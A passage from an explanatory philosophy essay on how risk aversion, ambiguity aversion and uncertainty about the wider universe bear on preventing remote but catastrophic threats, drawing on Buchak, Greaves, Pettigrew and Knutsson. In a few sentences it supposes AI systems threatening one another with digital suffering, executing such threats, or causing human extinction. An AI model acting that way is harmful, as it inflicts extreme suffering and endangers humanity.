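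Uncertainty about the floor may not help the sceptic either. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that there is a floor. If they average the views with and without a floor as they would average outcomes, the view without one counts for more as the disaster gets larger, until it outweighs the other. Beckstead and Thomas show that on this approach to moral uncertainty, anyone with any credence in recklessness must be reckless, and Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly. The result could equally be a reason to reject this way of averaging, which assumes that units of badness can be compared across the two views.

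### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Wilkinson borrowed the background-uncertainty argument from Tarsney, who had used it differently. On Tarsney's theory, as Russell describes it, stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices between risky prospects. If nothing else is uncertain, a certain loss of 99 units and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million are therefore incomparable, and people may choose either. But other things are always uncertain, such as how many inhabited planets there are and how much suffering they contain. With enough uncertainty of this kind, people must choose the option with the smaller expected loss, which here is the certain loss of 99.

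Wilkinson reports Tarsney's estimate that reasonable beliefs about the number of inhabited planets are spread widely enough to do this for chances of at least one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. A threat with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being executed falls well within that range, but one with a 1 in 10 trillion chance might not. The limit on long shots is therefore gradual, and nobody has to choose a cut-off.

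The limit also depends on the size of the certain loss. In Wilkinson's Cauchy example, the spread of the background has to be at least the certain loss divided by the probability of disaster. If someone would give up 10 units to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an executed threat, a spread of 100,000 units is enough, and uncertainty about other planets could easily exceed that. Comparing threats with all the incidental suffering in our own future requires a much larger spread. If that suffering fills 100 galaxies, then at the same probability the spread for the rest of the universe has to be at least a million galaxies' worth of such suffering. Tarsney's argument therefore supports modest sacrifices to prevent threats better than it supports the claim that threats outweigh everything else.

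It also has the feature Wilkinson complained about. If astronomers discovered exactly how much suffering the other planets contain, the requirement to prevent the unlikely disaster would disappear, even though the threat would be the same.

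## Two kinds of risk aversion and their opposite verdicts

People who would rather prevent a small harm for certain than gamble on preventing a remote catastrophe often call themselves risk-averse. They could mean that they fear the world turning out terribly, or that they fear their own efforts achieving nothing. Both attitudes conflict with premise 4, that outcomes count in proportion to their probability. But someone who fears terrible outcomes has more reason than an expected-value maximiser to prevent executed threats, while someone who fears wasted effort has much less.

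### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

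The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* to allow for such choices. Take an option with three possible outcomes, worth u₁, u₂ and u₃ from worst to best. Its value is

u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and P₃ is the probability of getting u₃. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the *risk function* r, which describes a person's attitude to risk. The function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so the person is risk-averse. The second reserve is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 birds to Sheila.

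Now suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an agent executes a threat and causes 1,000,000 units of suffering, and that otherwise nothing happens. The expected value is −1,000. With r(p) = p², the value is

−1,000,000 + 0.999² × 1,000,000 = −1,999

A person with this attitude would accept almost 2,000 units of certain suffering to remove the threat, about twice as much as an expected-value maximiser would. Risk aversion about outcomes therefore strengthens the case for preventing threats that are rarely carried out but have terrible results when they are.

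Aversion about outcomes, however, raises the importance of threats compared with likely harms, but hardly at all compared with other unlikely ones. This risk function roughly doubles the weight of any very unlikely worst outcome, so a one in a trillion chance counts as two in a trillion, but it does almost the same for other unlikely disasters. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance of 2 million units of suffering from executed threats, and a separate 1 per cent chance of a million units from incidental causes. Threats contribute 2,000 of the 12,000 expected units, or a sixth. After risk-weighting they contribute 3,998 of about 23,900, which is still about a sixth.

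Other risk functions have much larger effects. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), a disaster with a one in a trillion chance gets a weight of one in a million. Yet Sheila would behave much as before, valuing the second reserve at 29 birds instead of 25. People's everyday choices therefore reveal little about how much weight they should give to very remote disasters. Buchak counts only some rational attitudes to risk as reasonable, so extreme aversion might be rational but unreasonable.

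### Aversion to making no difference

Suppose someone can either avert 1 unit of suffering for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-million chance of averting 10,000,000. Expected value favours the project by 10 to 1. But if they apply r(p) = p² to the difference they make, the project is worth

0.000001² × 10,000,000 = 0.00001

The certain unit is now worth 100,000 times as much as the project.

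*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this attitude *difference-making risk aversion*. Its example is Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She believes that reducing extinction risk does the most expected good, but her money might have only a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. She is tempted to give to global health instead, where her money will probably help someone.

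Hilary Greaves explained the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Humanity will either go extinct early or it won't, and the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should therefore avoid working to prevent extinction. But she added that risk aversion normally means something else.

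The same project looks very different if the person applies their risk function to how the world turns out. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an agent executes a threat causing 10,000,000 units of suffering, and the project lowers that chance to 0.0999 per cent:

| Method | Value of averting 1 unit for certain | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 10 |
| r(p) = p², applied to outcomes | 1 | About 20 |
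| r(p) = p², applied to one's own difference | 1 | 0.00001 |

A large enough disaster still justifies the project, so this is not a probability threshold. At odds of one in a million, the project has to avert more than a trillion units to be better than averting one unit for certain. At one in ten million, it has to avert more than 100 trillion.

The two attitudes can disagree about whether a project is good or bad. The earlier project on commitment technology had a 0.02 per cent chance of preventing a million units of suffering and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a million, so its expected benefit was 100 units. Someone risk-averse about the difference they make doubles the weight of the possible harm and almost ignores the possible benefit, so they value the project at about −200. Someone risk-averse about outcomes considers only the total chance of a catastrophe. If the project lowers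 that chance from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, they value it at about +200.

Difference-making risk aversion gives the sceptic a reason to work on something other than threats, but no reason to doubt that threats account for most expected suffering.

### Whether a benevolent person can be averse in this way

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. One of their examples shows this with a coin toss. Here it is with amounts of suffering in place of goodness:

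| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering if the person does nothing | 30 | 40 |
| Suffering if they choose A | 20 | 30 |
| Suffering if they choose B | 30 | 10 |

A averts 10 units of suffering whichever way the coin lands. B averts nothing on heads and 30 units on tails, which is worth 7.5 units under r(p) = p², so a difference-averse person chooses A. But each option has a 50% chance of leaving 30 units of suffering. Otherwise, A leaves 20 units and B leaves 10, so B stochastically dominates A. Someone who cares only about how much suffering there is should therefore choose B.

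The attitude can also guarantee a group a worse outcome. In Greaves and colleagues' example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will save four lives. Each is averse to saving nobody, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, whereas the risky projects would have saved four lives without the harm.

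Suppose a million people each choose between averting 1 unit of suffering for certain and funding a different project against threats, each with a one-in-a-million chance of averting 10,000,000 units. Exactly one of the projects will work, but nobody knows which. If everyone funds a project, together they are certain to avert 10,000,000 units, compared with 1,000,000 if everyone takes the certain unit. Real projects against threats probably wouldn't guarantee exactly one success, because they all depend on the same future conflict.

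Benevolent people can also defeat their own aims by mistake, for example when two friends miss each other at lunch because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues reply that better information would solve the friends' problem, whereas Rio and Renzo already know everything relevant and fail only because of their preferences. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because someone could insist that benevolence is compatible with such failures.

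Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. But then they would need a reason to stop at two people. If they include everyone who could help, they are close to simply caring how the world turns out.

Another defence is based on the wish for a meaningful life. A donor who saves children from malaria has done something significant with their life, while one who funds a failed attempt to prevent a catastrophe may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the attitude, and they don't claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong. But they doubt that people who find meaning in being benevolent can find it in preferences that conflict with benevolence. This criticism seems right for donors who say they only want to reduce suffering, but it is weaker against those who openly want their own work to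 matter and are willing to prevent less expected suffering as a result.

The blog post *Better difference-making views* tries to repair the attitude instead, for example by sorting each option's possible outcomes before comparing them. In the coin example, this compares B's better result (10) with the better result of doing nothing (30), and B's worse result (30) with the worse result of doing nothing (40). B then averts 20 or 10 units, while A averts 10 either way, so B is better. The sceptic can accept this repair, since the one-in-a-million project still comes out at 0.00001. But even with the repair, Rio and Renzo would still choose the safe projects.

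Another proposal in the post is to stop treating inaction as the special baseline. Someone could then ask how much worse the safe option might turn out than the risky one. Most such views could support risky bets even more strongly than expected value does, so the sceptic can't rely on them.

### A theory that can rank extinction above survival

Aversion about outcomes has a troubling consequence of its own. Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long future and make it go well. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weight that each future gets if r(p) = p^1.5, a milder aversion than p²:

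| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

He then compares a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount. The other futures keep their relative probabilities. An expected-value maximiser prefers the first charity, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. The risk-averse person has the opposite preference, and would rather raise the chance of extinction than do nothing, and rather do nothing than lower it.

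Most of this reversal comes from discounting the happy future, whose weight is about 1/300 of its probability. The miserable future's weight is only one and a half times its probability. The result depends on the assumption that the happy future is very unlikely. If it had an even chance, its weight would be 35 per cent and survival would rank far above extinction.

In this model, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1 until risk-weighting is applied, which makes the miserable future outweigh the happy one by almost 5 to 1. Executed threats could take the place of the miserable future. Risk-weighting would then make it easier to defend the outweighing claim, that the badness of executed threats exceeds all the good at stake.

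Pettigrew also suggests that people who aren't risk-averse may have to choose as if they were. He imagines a lead hiker, roped to seven others, who can't consult them before deciding whether to climb a dangerous section. Three of the group would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the majority would continue, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Future generations will probably include many cautious people too.

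He doesn't recommend acting on either argument. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with consequentialism, and says he doesn't know what to conclude. He found the ranking fairly stable when he changed the probability of extinction, but less so when the charities also improved the futures in which people survive. Adding value for art, science and other achievements can also reverse the ranking. With r(p) = p^1.5, it reverses once these achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as good.

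Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, challenge the hiker argument. They think a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented explains the case better. Such a duty would also explain why someone may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without finding out how the friend feels about risk.

They also argue that deferring to future people's attitudes may be unworkable, since our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will grow up cautious and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or they can wait and have a different child, who will grow up bold and is certain to have a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, and the bold child's would favour not having waited, so whichever child they have, deferring to that child's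 attitude implies that they should have made the other choice. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* also disputes that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations.

Even a very risk-averse person has better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that shifting probability from a miserable future to middling and happy ones is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They also think that realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as more powerful weapons or a faster race to advanced AI, would make a miserable future more likely. Human extinction also wouldn't prevent threats between AI systems if the systems themselves caused it, because they would still be around to threaten each other.

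Another of their examples shows that aversion about outcomes can count against gaining the ability to prevent a disaster. There is a 30 per cent chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2 on a single planet, so a risk-averse person would rather have no civilisation there. Humanity can go extinct now, or it can first wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on a second planet. Going extinct now is worth −2, because the second planet still faces the gamble, but waiting is worth −15.5. Waiting is worse because it adds a middle outcome, no civilisation on either planet, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

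Suffering-focused authors have their own reasons not to act on a ranking like Pettigrew's. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, doubts that positive value exists and sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet. But he distinguishes being extinct from becoming extinct, and argues that people should treat involuntary extinction through mass death like any other involuntary mass death, which for billions of people would mean billions of personal disasters. He also wants people to become more compassionate and cautious and less aggressive, and cites Magnus Vinding's list of virtues for reducing suffering, which includes honesty, integrity and cooperativeness. A plan to kill people based on a calculation about the far future would conflict with these views. Knutsson recommends preventing dangerous conflicts and helping the victims of wars of aggression, goals that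 people with very different views about extinction can support.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Every gamble so far in this section has had known probabilities. People may also dislike not knowing the probabilities, which is called *ambiguity aversion*. If one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they need to draw.

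One model of this attitude evaluates an option under every probability the evidence allows, then averages the best and worst results:

value = (1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value

An ambiguity-averse person has an α above 0.5, so the lowest expected value gets more weight than the highest. Suppose the prize is $100 and the share of winning balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. With α = 0.7, the bet on that urn is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = $46, compared with $50 for the first urn.

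As with risk aversion, how much weight a person gives threats depends on what they dislike being uncertain about. If the chance that an agent executes a million-unit threat is somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100, the expected harm is between 0.01 and 10,000 units. Someone with α = 0.7 who cares about the state of the world treats this threat as a loss of about 7,000 units. They would give up much more to remove it than an expected harm of 0.01 units would justify.

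Now suppose the same person wants to be confident about the effect of their own work. The evidence is consistent with a project preventing an expected 300 units of suffering, causing an expected 300, or having any effect in between. They value the project at 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 300 = −120 and choose to do nothing.

Greaves and colleagues find the second attitude less objectionable than its counterpart for risk, because on reasonable definitions it needn't violate stochastic dominance. But it can lead to collective failure. Suppose Bussaba saves lives if a ball drawn from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana saves lives if it is red. Winning with the known urn saves 10 lives, and winning with the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both choose the unknown urn, one of them is certain to win. If each dislikes not knowing her own chance of winning, both choose the known urn and do less good.

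They also question whether ambiguity favours near-term charity at all. The immediate effects of such charity are better understood, but its effects on the distant future may be at least as uncertain as those of work on extinction. A donor who funds bednets instead of work on AI threats could likewise face at least as much uncertainty about the distant future.

### Imposing a risk on someone who has not agreed to it

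Some people object to a risk without calculating its expected value in any form. In *My moral view* (2023), Knutsson describes his view as suffering-focused but not based on an overarching theory. He draws on the ethics of risk, in which philosophers ask who creates a risk, who bears it, who benefits and who has agreed to it. He argues that creating a risk always needs a justification, and that larger benefits to other people aren't enough to justify exposing someone to extreme suffering without their consent.

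He is especially critical of imposing such a risk for a *pure benefit*, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. It seems acceptable to put pedestrians at some extra risk by driving a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual, if this could spare the injured person chronic pain, but it seems wrong to impose the same risk only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

Projects to fill space with happy beings have most of the features that worry him. The harm could be extreme, and future beings can't consent to the risk. If the harm happened, its victims would get nothing in return, because the happy beings would belong to a future that never came about. The same reasoning applies to a company that builds AI systems able to threaten one another with the suffering of digital minds. If it does so to create more happiness or to enrich its owners, it could be acting wrongly even if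 the systems never carry out a threat and the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

This view applies more directly to people who create the danger than to those who could help prevent it. Knutsson suggests, without relying on the idea, that failing to act may count less as imposing a risk, or not at all. A developer who builds the systems therefore has more to justify than a donor who gives to a hospital instead of funding work on threats. Knutsson also considers it plausible that approval of revenge and of carrying out threats makes astronomical suffering more likely. If so, that would be a reason not to train AI systems to treat carrying out a threat as a matter of honour.

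But almost everything people do creates some risk for others. A careful driver might still kill someone, and harmless-looking software might one day help an AI system execute a threat. Knutsson allows that good enough reasons can justify a risk, but a developer with a one in a trillion chance of contributing to such a disaster still has to judge whether their reasons are good enough.
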